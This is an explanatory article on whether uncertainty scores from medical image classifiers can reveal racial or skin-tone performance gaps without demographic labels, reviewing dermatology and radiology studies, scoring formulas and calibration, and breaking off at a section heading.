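# Using uncertainty scores to detect racial bias in medical image classifiers without demographic labels

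## Why can a hospital not simply measure whether a model works equally well for everyone?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns an answer about disease. Some classifiers make more mistakes for patients with dark skin, or for patients of one race, than for everyone else. To measure this difference, a hospital has to compare the mistakes in each group, which requires knowing the correct diagnosis and the patient's group for every image. Hospitals that run a classifier often have neither. One proposed alternative is an uncertainty score, a number that software computes from the classifier alone and that should be higher when the classifier's output is less reliable. The idea is that if the score is higher where the classifier makes more mistakes, a hospital could monitor the score instead.

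### From an image to a decision

For the classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, three per pixel. A neural network passes this list through many layers of weighted sums. Its developers set the weights by training: they feed in images with known diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match. Out of the last layer comes one raw number z for each possible answer, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these into positive values that add up to 1:

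$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw numbers of 1.0 for "benign" and 0.2 for "malignant" become 0.69 and 0.31. The 0.31 is the model's score for malignancy, and somebody has to pick a threshold to turn it into a decision. This lesion counts as benign with a threshold of 0.5 but as a suspected cancer with a threshold of 0.25.

Two common performance measures depend on the choice of threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the model calls positive, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy images that it calls positive. Lowering the threshold can raise either measure but never lowers them. A third measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means the model does no better than chance. A subgroup gap is the difference in a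 stated performance measure between two groups of patients. The measure has to be stated because a model can have a wide gap on one measure and hardly any on another.

### The evidence from skin images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built the dataset that most later work relies on. Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) contains 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so the diagnoses do not depend on visual inspection. The team also recorded each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-step scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). There are 208 images of types 1–2, 241 of types 3–4 and 207 of types 5–6. For each lesion on dark skin, the team looked for a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis and sex, a similar age and a biopsy from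 the same three years. The light group had 49 cancers and the dark group had 48, so a difference in performance is hard to attribute to one group having more cancer.

The team then ran three existing classifiers on the images.

| Model | AUROC, FST 1–2 | AUROC, FST 5–6 | Sensitivity, FST 1–2 | Sensitivity, FST 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
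| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | poor | poor |

DeepDerm caught about 34 of 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of 48 on dark skin. HAM 10000 had the widest AUROC gap of the three models but no significant gap in sensitivity, because at the threshold its developers had set, it called most lesions benign regardless of skin tone. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would have concluded that it worked equally well on light and dark skin. Its overall sensitivity was 0.04 on a smaller, 440-image version of the dataset, described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021).

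These results are old (the ModelDerm outputs date from December 2020), and skin tone was not the only cause of the gaps. When the team kept only common diseases, ModelDerm's AUROC gap disappeared, though the other two models kept theirs. Further training on DDI images closed the gap for both models whose weights the team could adjust. DeepDerm, for example, reached 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark. But this training used the kind of data that hospitals tend to lack.

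A year before the 656-image study, Groh, Harris and colleagues released Fitzpatrick17k in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. The dataset has 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases, most with no known biopsy, and includes 3.6 times as many images of the two lightest skin types as of the two darkest. A network trained on most of the images and tested on a random fifth named the right condition 20.2% of the time. Its accuracy had no steady relation to skin type: 15.8% on type 1 (the lightest), 28.9% on type 5 and 15.5% on type 6 (the darkest). A pattern appeared only when they restricted the training data to certain skin types. A network trained on types 1–2 alone got 15.9% right on type 3 and 9.0% on type 6. One trained on types 5–6 alone got 12.9% right on type 4 and 4.4% on type 1. In these tests, accuracy was lower on skin types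 further from those in the training images, whether they were lighter or darker.

More recent results are about as mixed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone and found an AUROC of 0.89 for types 1–3 and 0.82 for types 4–6. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four consumer apps, which gave the correct diagnosis in 25.0% of attempts on the lightest skin and 18.4% on the darkest. That difference is only nine answers out of 136, so it is weak evidence of a gap.

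Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tested four newer models on DDI, using each as a fixed feature extractor with a simple classifier on top. They found gaps between skin-tone groups of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes, so that a common class cannot dominate). One model did worst on the lightest skin, another on the darkest. Chance alone would produce some gap, because they defined it as the best group minus the worst, which can never be negative, and each test group had only 55 to 77 images.

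The larger drop in performance came from a change in disease. A model trained on skin cancers scored 0.62 on familiar conditions but 0.21 on a collection full of rashes and infections. The effects of disease and skin tone are not directly comparable, because the DDI test has two possible answers and the other test has seven. Still, some of what looks like a skin-tone problem in a real clinic is probably due to the mix of diseases there. The patients get the same results either way, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to find the cause.

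### Skin tone is not race

All of these comparisons are between skin tones, whereas race is a social category that medical datasets usually record as patients report it. The two correspond only loosely, as the making of DDI shows. To find patients with dark skin, the Stanford team searched the records for people who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, then determined each person's skin type from clinic notes and photographs. Some had type 3 or 4 skin. The team chose the light-skinned matches regardless of race. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) describes SCIN, a set of 5,033 cases that members of the public photographed themselves, with race and skin type recorded in separate fields.

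Racial gaps also occur in radiology, where a check based on skin tone is impossible because the images don't show skin. Chest X-ray classifiers systematically underdiagnose Black patients, according to *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), and neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images far better than radiologists can.

The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to classify how skin reacts to the sun, so it also doesn't quite measure skin colour. Type 1 always burns and never tans, and type 6 never burns (*CAMEO*, 2026). *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues, 2019) calls it a subjective judgement of sunburn risk. Annotators working from atlas photographs can't ask the patient about sunburn, so they guess from the picture. Groh and colleagues compared their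 annotators' labels with a dermatologist's on 312 images. Exact agreement ranged from 25% for type 3 to 59% for type 6, and agreement to within one type ranged from 71% to 85%.

Comparing skin types 1–2 with types 5–6 can mostly still work despite that much noise, but finer comparisons may not. Coarser grouping can also cause problems. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (King, 2025) found that merging types 1 to 4 into a single training group could make a classifier worse, and argues for moving fairness research to a different skin tone scale.

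### What the auditor is missing

To repeat the DDI exercise on its own patients, a hospital needs more than the model's output for each image. It also needs a diagnosis label (the confirmed correct answer) and a demographic label (the patient's race, skin tone, sex or age). *Unsupervised bias discovery in medical image segmentation* (Gaggion, Echeveste and colleagues, 2023), which studies software that outlines organs on X-rays, gives the usual reasons these labels are missing. Privacy concerns keep demographic data separate from the images, and expert labels take time and money.

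Sometimes the auditor has diagnoses but no record of which group each patient belongs to. This is usual for skin-image collections. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* puts the share of images with a skin-type label at 2.1%, and Dowie (2025), in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, cites a review of 232 studies in which 1.3% described skin type. The DDI team wanted to try training methods that even out performance across groups, but had no skin types for their training images and used the source of each image as a stand-in. Hospital records can also be incomplete. For a set of 2,500 Stanford cases in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), researchers had to judge skin type from images wherever the health record omitted it. Software can also estimate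 skin tone from the pixels, as Kinyanjui and colleagues did, but it introduces its own errors. Without some such substitute, the auditor can compute error rates overall, by disease or by camera, but cannot split any of them by race.

Other hospitals record patients' race but lack confirmed diagnoses, as when a model has just moved to a new clinic. Waiting for diagnoses only partly helps, because doctors do not routinely biopsy lesions that look harmless. If they trust a model that has wrongly called a cancer benign, the mistake may not be confirmed until much later. Having dermatologists label the photographs would be cheaper, but on DDI their sensitivity was 0.72 for light skin and 0.59 for dark skin. An auditor who treated their labels as the truth would be judging the model against labels that miss a larger share of cancers in dark-skinned patients.

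A hospital may have neither, only images and the model's outputs. The manufacturer's evidence may not make up for this. *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care, in 2024, it warned that sensitivity data for skin types 4 to 6 were limited.

### The proposal and its two links

Uncertainty scores are appealing because they need no diagnostic or demographic labels once the model is running. But to infer racial bias from them, an auditor has to assume that uncertainty rises with error and that error rates differ by group, so that patients with high scores belong disproportionately to one race or skin tone.

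Some evidence supports the idea. López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content*, report a score that correlated strongly with both error and the underrepresentation of dark skin in the training data. However, their model compresses and redraws skin images rather than diagnosing them. Using the same general type of model, López-Pérez, Hauberg and Feragen (2025), in *Are generative models fair?*, had found that the redrawn images were less accurate for dark skin, but the model's built-in measure of uncertainty was about the same for dark and lighter skin. Gaggion and colleagues write that, in organ outlining, methods of this sort depend heavily on the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

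Uncertainty can track a model's errors even when those errors don't track race. The Fitzpatrick17k network got four out of five images wrong in the random test, with no consistent pattern by skin type. A perfect uncertainty score would have been high on all of those images without being evidence of racial bias. For Kunwor and colleagues' model, which was trained on cancer, a perfect score would rise on rashes regardless of who had them.

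Even with both links intact, the arithmetic can hide a gap. Take a model that makes errors on 30% of patients in a group that is 5% of the hospital's population, and on 10% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.11$$

A second model makes errors on 11% of patients in every group. Even if the hospital had an uncertainty score that tracked error perfectly, so that its average equaled the error rate, the average would be 0.11 for both models. An overall error rate of 11% is compatible with any error rate in the small group. If a model were wrong about every patient in that group, a 6.3% error rate among the rest would still give 11% overall.

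An auditor can learn more from individual scores than from their average, but still can't tell whether the model is fair. Suppose the score marked every wrong prediction and no right one. Among 10,000 patients, it would mark 1,100 cases for either model. With the unfair model, 150 of those cases would come from the small group, and with the fair one, 55. A doctor could usefully review the marked cases one by one. But the score does not include the patients' race, and a cluster of high scores could just as well come from a rare disease or a bad camera. To find out whether 150 or 55 of the marked cases come from the small group, someone has to know which patients belong to it.

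## What do uncertainty scores measure, and how are they computed?

No real score marks every wrong prediction and no right one. The scores that hospitals can actually use come from the classifier's own probabilities, and the simplest is one minus the largest of them:

$$u = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

For a lesion with probabilities of 0.69 for benign and 0.31 for malignant, the uncertainty score is 0.31. With two possible answers, the score ranges from 0, when one answer has a probability of 1, to 0.5, when both are equally likely.

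*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates a known weakness of this score with a sketch in which a two-class classifier gives a probability of 1 to a point far from all its training data. Other settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about as well but given a different answer at that point. A trained network has only one setting, and the softmax turns its raw outputs into probabilities however little the image resembles the training images. Checking whether other settings agree requires predictions from several of them.

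### Several predictions for one image

Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random selection of the network's internal units to zero, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, and from then on the same image always gives the same output. For Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on:

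1. The software feeds the image through the network with a random selection of units (one in ten, say) set to zero, and records the probabilities.
2. It feeds the same image through again with a new random selection, which gives slightly different probabilities.
3. After many such runs, it averages the probabilities to get the prediction and uses their spread to measure uncertainty.

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) used 100 runs per image in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*. Fewer runs are often enough. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studied software that outlines structures in medical images, found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 runs.

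Gal and Ghahramani showed that these runs approximate a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single best setting. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) questioned this interpretation. They argued that the range of plausible weights should depend on the training data, but developers often choose the dropout rate without reference to the data. They thought it more natural to see dropout as an average over many related networks.

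A standard deep ensemble uses separate networks, five by default, that differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they go through the full training set. They therefore end up with different weights. Every image goes through all five networks, and the software averages their probabilities. The team that introduced the method also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, but performance got worse. Medical researchers don't always use the name this way. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) lists several segmentation (outlining) studies that applied it to networks from cross-validation, a testing procedure in which each network trains on a different part of the data.

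The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It estimates how quickly the fit to the training data gets worse as the weights move away from their trained values. If a weight can change a lot without making the fit much worse, the data barely constrain it. The method then draws new sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values, which is wider for weights that the data constrain less. Each set gives its own prediction. López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues' SLUG score for redrawn skin images builds on this method. One limitation is that all the draws stay close to a single solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can end up at quite different ones.

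### The formulas, and two images

The probability of answer $k$ in run $t$ is $p_{t,k}$, and its average over all $T$ runs is $\bar p_k$. A run can be a dropout run, a member of an ensemble or a Laplace draw. With multiple runs, the score based on one minus the largest probability becomes $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$.

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the possible answers:

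$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

It is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With two answers its maximum is 0.693, in units called nats.

Predictive variance measures how much the probabilities differ between runs. For each of the $K$ answers, the software averages the squared distance from the mean, and then it averages over the answers:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(p_{t,k} - \bar p_k\right)^2$$

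Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

The subtraction removes the uncertainty within each run. The remainder comes from disagreement between runs and is 0 if they all give the same probabilities.

For example, images A and B could both have a mean probability of disease of 0.5. Every run gives 0.5 for image A, while half the runs give 0.1 and the other half give 0.9 for image B.

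| Score | Image A (every run 0.5) | Image B (half 0.1, half 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One minus largest probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Predictive variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.368 |

On image B, each run's prediction is 0.4 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Each run has an entropy of −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325. Subtracting this from the entropy of the mean prediction, 0.693, gives a mutual information of 0.368. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast and compares the split runs to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

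The table also shows that the two images have the same entropy. With two possible answers, entropy and one minus the largest probability always rank images in the same order, because both depend only on how far the mean is from 0.5. Their scales differ, however, and conventions vary between papers. Lu and colleagues divide entropy by the number of possible answers, which would give 0.347 for both images. A hospital that borrows a threshold from a paper should first check which formula the paper used.

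### Why a rare group should raise uncertainty, and why it may not

Researchers usually explain the difference between images A and B with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin lesion that some dermatologists call malignant and others benign because its visible features are ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it.

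*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes the usual method for splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The total is the entropy of the runs' average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the runs' entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two (the mutual information). Image A's uncertainty of 0.693 is all aleatoric, while image B has 0.325 of aleatoric and 0.368 of epistemic uncertainty.

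The epistemic part of uncertainty seems useful for finding bias. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin. The light-skin images rule out most weight settings that would misread light skin, but the 50 dark-skin images rule out far fewer that would misread dark skin, so networks that agree about light skin can still disagree about dark skin. Mutual information and variance should then be higher for the rare group.

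Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles gave higher uncertainty on kinds of data missing from training. Lu and colleagues trained a network to classify mammograms by breast density. Extremely dense breasts made up 7.1% of the images and had a mean predictive variance of 0.0050, compared with 0.0033 for the most common category, which made up 43.2%. Because density was the label being predicted, this is evidence about rare labels rather than rare patient groups. They found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty.

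Networks with too little data may all make the same mistake, but the argument assumes they make different ones. Suppose five networks each give a melanoma on dark skin a 0.05 probability of being malignant. Variance and mutual information are 0, entropy is 0.199, and one minus the largest probability is 0.05. Every score is low, and no other formula applied to those five numbers could reveal the error. This can happen in a deep ensemble because its members share all their training data. If the few cancers on dark skin in that data are unusual or mislabeled, every member learns from the same bad examples.

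Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate the problem on simulated data, where they know the true curve and noise level. They trained an ensemble to fit a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. The ensemble's members all smoothed over the wiggles in much the same way. Because their wrong predictions agreed, the epistemic estimate was low there, and the error was counted as aleatoric uncertainty even though that part of the data had almost no noise. The researchers then trained networks on 20 separate datasets from the same source, with ten random starts for each. The predictions varied more across all these networks than within the ensemble, which was trained on only one dataset. The researchers advise treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

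A larger study found a similar pattern. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on tables of real measurements with simulated outcomes, which allowed the true uncertainty to be calculated. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible answers better than they tracked the model's expected error, because they missed its systematic mistakes. Both studies predict numbers instead of classifying images, but the same reasoning applies to image classification.

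Chest X-rays provide a likely example of such a mistake. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on one hospital system's images and tested them on another's. For the DenseNet design, heat maps of the regions that influenced the output centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all eight confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many collapsed lungs at the training hospital occurred after a catheter was inserted on the right side, and that the network therefore learned the location instead of the disease. Heat maps are only suggestive, and this was one network, not an ensemble, but five DenseNets trained on those images could easily pick up the same shortcut. Mixing designs might help, since a ResNet trained on the same images relied less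 on one region and had four confident false alarms, compared with DenseNet's eight.

### How to test a score

Testing an uncertainty score requires images with confirmed diagnoses. The basic test is whether wrong predictions get higher scores than right ones. Researchers often measure this with an AUROC for errors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one.

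The tutorial *UQMIA* (2026) describes another test, which imitates referral, the practice of sending the most uncertain cases to a human. The tester removes cases, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the error rate among the rest against coverage, the share of cases the model still decides. If the score is good, the error rate falls quickly as coverage shrinks. The area under this curve summarizes the result, and a smaller area is better.

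Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, using a five-network ensemble on 5,000 ultrasound images. The ensemble was wrong about 11% of the time, so a useless score would have given an area of about 0.11. The area was 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for predictive variance and 0.031 for one minus the largest probability, so all three were useful and the simplest was the best. The two-image example suggests why, since mutual information is 0 when every run gives 0.5, even though we can expect the model to be wrong on half of such images.

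Other methods do not reliably outperform the simple score, the largest probability. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared it with dropout, the Laplace approximation, ensembles and other methods on six medical datasets, and none was consistently better. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested the idea that a prediction is unreliable if slightly rotating, blurring or brightening the image changes it. On unaltered images from natural and medical datasets, a score based on this idea was worse at finding errors than the largest probability. For one family of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation. It did better than the largest probability on some noisy images and on images altered to fool the model.

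Ranking is not the only thing that matters. A doctor who sees "90% malignant" will reasonably take the number at face value. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $y$ the true one and $c$ the probability the model attaches to its answer, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\hat y = y \mid c = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

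Among all predictions with a confidence of 0.9, then, 90% are right. When mean confidence exceeds accuracy, the difference is the model's overconfidence. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, for which researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

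A model can be well calibrated and still have a useless uncertainty score. If it attaches 0.89 to every answer and is right 89% of the time, its calibration error is 0, but nobody can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An average over all patients can also hide poor calibration in one group. (Conformal prediction, a different approach, replaces the single confidence with a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate.)

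The standard way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by one constant, $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 become 0.60 and 0.40. This changes the model's confidence but not its answer. Developers need images with known diagnoses to choose $T$, and the result depends on how accurate those diagnoses are. In a simulation by Tao and colleagues, scaling to the majority vote of several annotators cut the calibration error measured against that vote from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the error measured against the annotators' full range of opinions from 6.26% to 9.64%.

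### What happens at a new hospital

Recent tests have mostly found poor calibration on images from new sources. In Zhang and colleagues' X-ray study, AUROC fell from 0.91–0.94 at the original hospital system to 0.81–0.86 at the new one. The team had fitted temperature scaling on 202 images from the original system, where the networks were slightly underconfident, so the correction made them more confident. At the new hospital, the correction barely changed the calibration error, but it raised the mean confidence of wrong answers for both network designs and both diseases. For a ResNet trained to detect fluid around the lungs, that confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.76. That network was already poorly calibrated there, with an error of 0.181. The same design had an error of only 0.022 for pneumothorax, yet its wrong answers had a mean confidence of 0.83 even before the correction. Calibration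 error is an average over all predictions, so it can be small when most predictions are right, even if the wrong ones are very confident.

Sadib and colleagues applied their thyroid ensemble to 614 images from an outside dataset without adjusting anything. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190. Uncertainty also rose, so a mutual-information threshold meant to accept half of the original images accepted only 20.5% of the outside ones. Under the team's main referral policy, which also refers images with middling probabilities, the share sent to a radiologist rose from 31.1% to 63.0%.

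But referral didn't catch all the confident mistakes. Among images for which the system still recommended a biopsy, the share that were malignant fell from 95.1% to 62.4% in the outside dataset. Cancer was less common there (38% of images, against 71%), which alone would have lowered that share to roughly 83%. The rest of the drop came from worse predictions that passed the uncertainty check.

*Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found that higher entropy and mutual information went with less accurate tumour outlines on images from outside the training data, though average uncertainty stayed low. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted data,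 but methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data.

A hospital can't easily tell in advance which calibration method will suit its images. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods for medical models that combine images and text. For most of the models tested on retinal photographs, the ranking on familiar data was either unrelated or inversely related to the ranking on outside data. The hospital could recalibrate on its own images, but this normally requires confirmed diagnoses, which it may lack. Some methods don't need diagnoses, but Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that they often fail when the new images are very different from the old ones.

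A jump in uncertainty after a model moves to a new hospital is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model is working.

### How far to trust the split

The epistemic and aleatoric parts of an uncertainty score are hard to separate in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated in an ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the second estimate added almost no information. This makes it harder for an auditor to use high epistemic uncertainty in a group of patients as a sign that the training data contained too few of them.

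Other tests find a partial separation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) used photographs of faces whose expressions several people had labelled. Disagreement among the labellers is a reasonable stand-in for ambiguity in the image, so it should correlate with the aleatoric part and not the epistemic part. Its correlation was 0.657 with the aleatoric part and 0.586 with the epistemic part, a real but small difference. Some overlap is unavoidable, according to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), and computing both parts from the same outputs adds to it.

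Models may separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty better if they learn each from different information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that in such a model, epistemic uncertainty was higher for incorrect predictions, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions and followed human disagreement. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) estimates aleatoric uncertainty with a second ensemble, trained on experts' graded opinions. Both methods need extra human labels, at least for aleatoric uncertainty, and a hospital that buys a finished classifier is unlikely to have them.

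For an ordinary ensemble or dropout model, mutual information directly measures only disagreement between runs. Sadib and colleagues use it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but they don't claim that it completely separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Scarce training data is one cause of disagreement. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, notes that poor image quality, normally a source of aleatoric uncertainty, can also make ensemble members disagree, because the scans no longer look like the training scans. One group of patients may therefore have higher mutual information than another because their clinic has an older scanner that produces poorer images.

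## Does uncertainty rise on darker skin when a model does worse there?

In tests on skin photographs, one uncertainty score rose on darker skin and another did not. Most of this evidence comes from two linked 2025 studies of variational autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct images and do not give diagnoses, so the results apply only indirectly to diagnostic software.

### A model that redraws images

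In a variational autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent code, and a second, the decoder, reconstructs the image from that code. The model's error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction.

For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw from that range:

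$$z = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

This $\sigma$, the latent standard deviation, is the model's built-in measure of uncertainty. One might expect it to be larger for unfamiliar images, but nothing in the training ensures this. Two penalties pull on $\sigma$ in opposite directions. The penalty for bad copies pushes it towards 0, because noise in the code spoils the copy. The other penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, and for one number it is

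$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

which is smallest when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. The encoder learns a compromise between the two on its training images. For an image unlike any of those, $\sigma$ is just one more output from a network that has never seen anything similar.

### The built-in score missed the gap

In *Are generative models fair?*, López-Pérez and colleagues trained generative models on Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of atlas photographs. They held out 500 images of skin types 1–2 and 500 of types 5–6 for testing. They drew three training sets of 1,668 images each from the rest: one with only light skin, one with half light and half dark, and one with only dark. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

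Each group's error fell as its share of the training images rose, but dark skin still had the higher error when the images were split evenly between the groups. Its error was also slightly higher when each group was tested with a model trained only on its own skin types, and clearly higher when each was tested with a model trained only on the other group's skin types. The errors ranged from roughly 0.02 to 0.09.

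The latent standard deviation did not show this pattern. Its averages lay between about 0.47 and 0.54, and its distribution was much the same for light and dark test images regardless of the training set. It fell for both groups as the share of dark training images rose. Monitoring it would not have revealed that the model reconstructed dark-skinned patients' images less accurately.

The half-and-half training may not have been quite as balanced as it sounds. López-Pérez and colleagues count 7,755 images of types 1–2 in the collection but only 2,168 of types 5–6, so 1,668 dark images remained after they had set aside the test set. They drew the training sets "with replacement", which could mean that the same image might appear several times in one set. In that case, a half-and-half set would have contained about 660 distinct dark images and 790 distinct light ones, and the dark group would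 have been at a small disadvantage. (If the phrase only means that the three sets could share images, there is no such problem.)

Repeated images can't explain the whole gap, though. An all-light training set would have had about 1,490 distinct images, and an all-dark one about 1,050. The light-trained models still did worse on dark skin than the dark-trained models did on light skin.

### How SLUG works

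In *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content*, López-Pérez and colleagues built a different score for the same type of model, called SLUG (Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Global) and based on the Laplace approximation. The score is high if the model's copy of an image would change a lot when the weights change in ways that the training images do not rule out.

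1. For the image in question, the software works out how much each output value would change if each weight changed slightly. These numbers form a table, the Jacobian $J$, with one row per output value and one column per weight. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 output values, so $J$ has 49,152 rows.
2. The software then uses the training images to find the directions that training has fixed, meaning the combined changes of weights that would do most damage to the model's fit. It adds up $J^\top H J$ over all the training images, where $H$ describes how sharply the training penalty curves as the outputs change. The leading eigenvectors of this sum are the fixed directions, and they form the columns of a matrix $U$.
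3. The software removes the fixed directions from $J$ and treats all the others as completely free. It squares the changes that remain and adds them up over all output values:

$$\text{SLUG}(x) = \text{Tr}\!\left(J(x)\,(I - UU^\top)\,J(x)^\top\right)$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output value, and training has fixed the first weight but left the second free. For image A, the output changes by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 0.5 per unit of the second. For image B, the changes are 1 and 2. The output is more sensitive to the weights overall for image A, but the score depends only on the free weight, so A's score is 0.5² = 0.25 and B's is 2² = 4.

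For a real image, an exact answer would require a separate calculation for each of the 49,152 output values. The software takes a shortcut with random numbers. If $r_i$ is the list of changes that remain for output $i$, it multiplies each list by its own random number $\varepsilon_i$, adds the lists together and takes the squared length of the result. On average, this gives the right total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|\sum_i \varepsilon_i r_i\Big\|^2\right] = \sum_i \|r_i\|^2$$

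The products of different outputs cancel out on average because their random numbers are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. López-Pérez and colleagues use 500 random draws per image, so the resulting standard error is at most √(2/500) of the score, or about 6%.

SLUG has two practical drawbacks compared with the largest probability. It has no natural scale, so a value of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with values for other images. Step 2 also requires the training images, so a hospital that buys a finished model would depend on the manufacturer to supply $U$.

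### SLUG rose with the error

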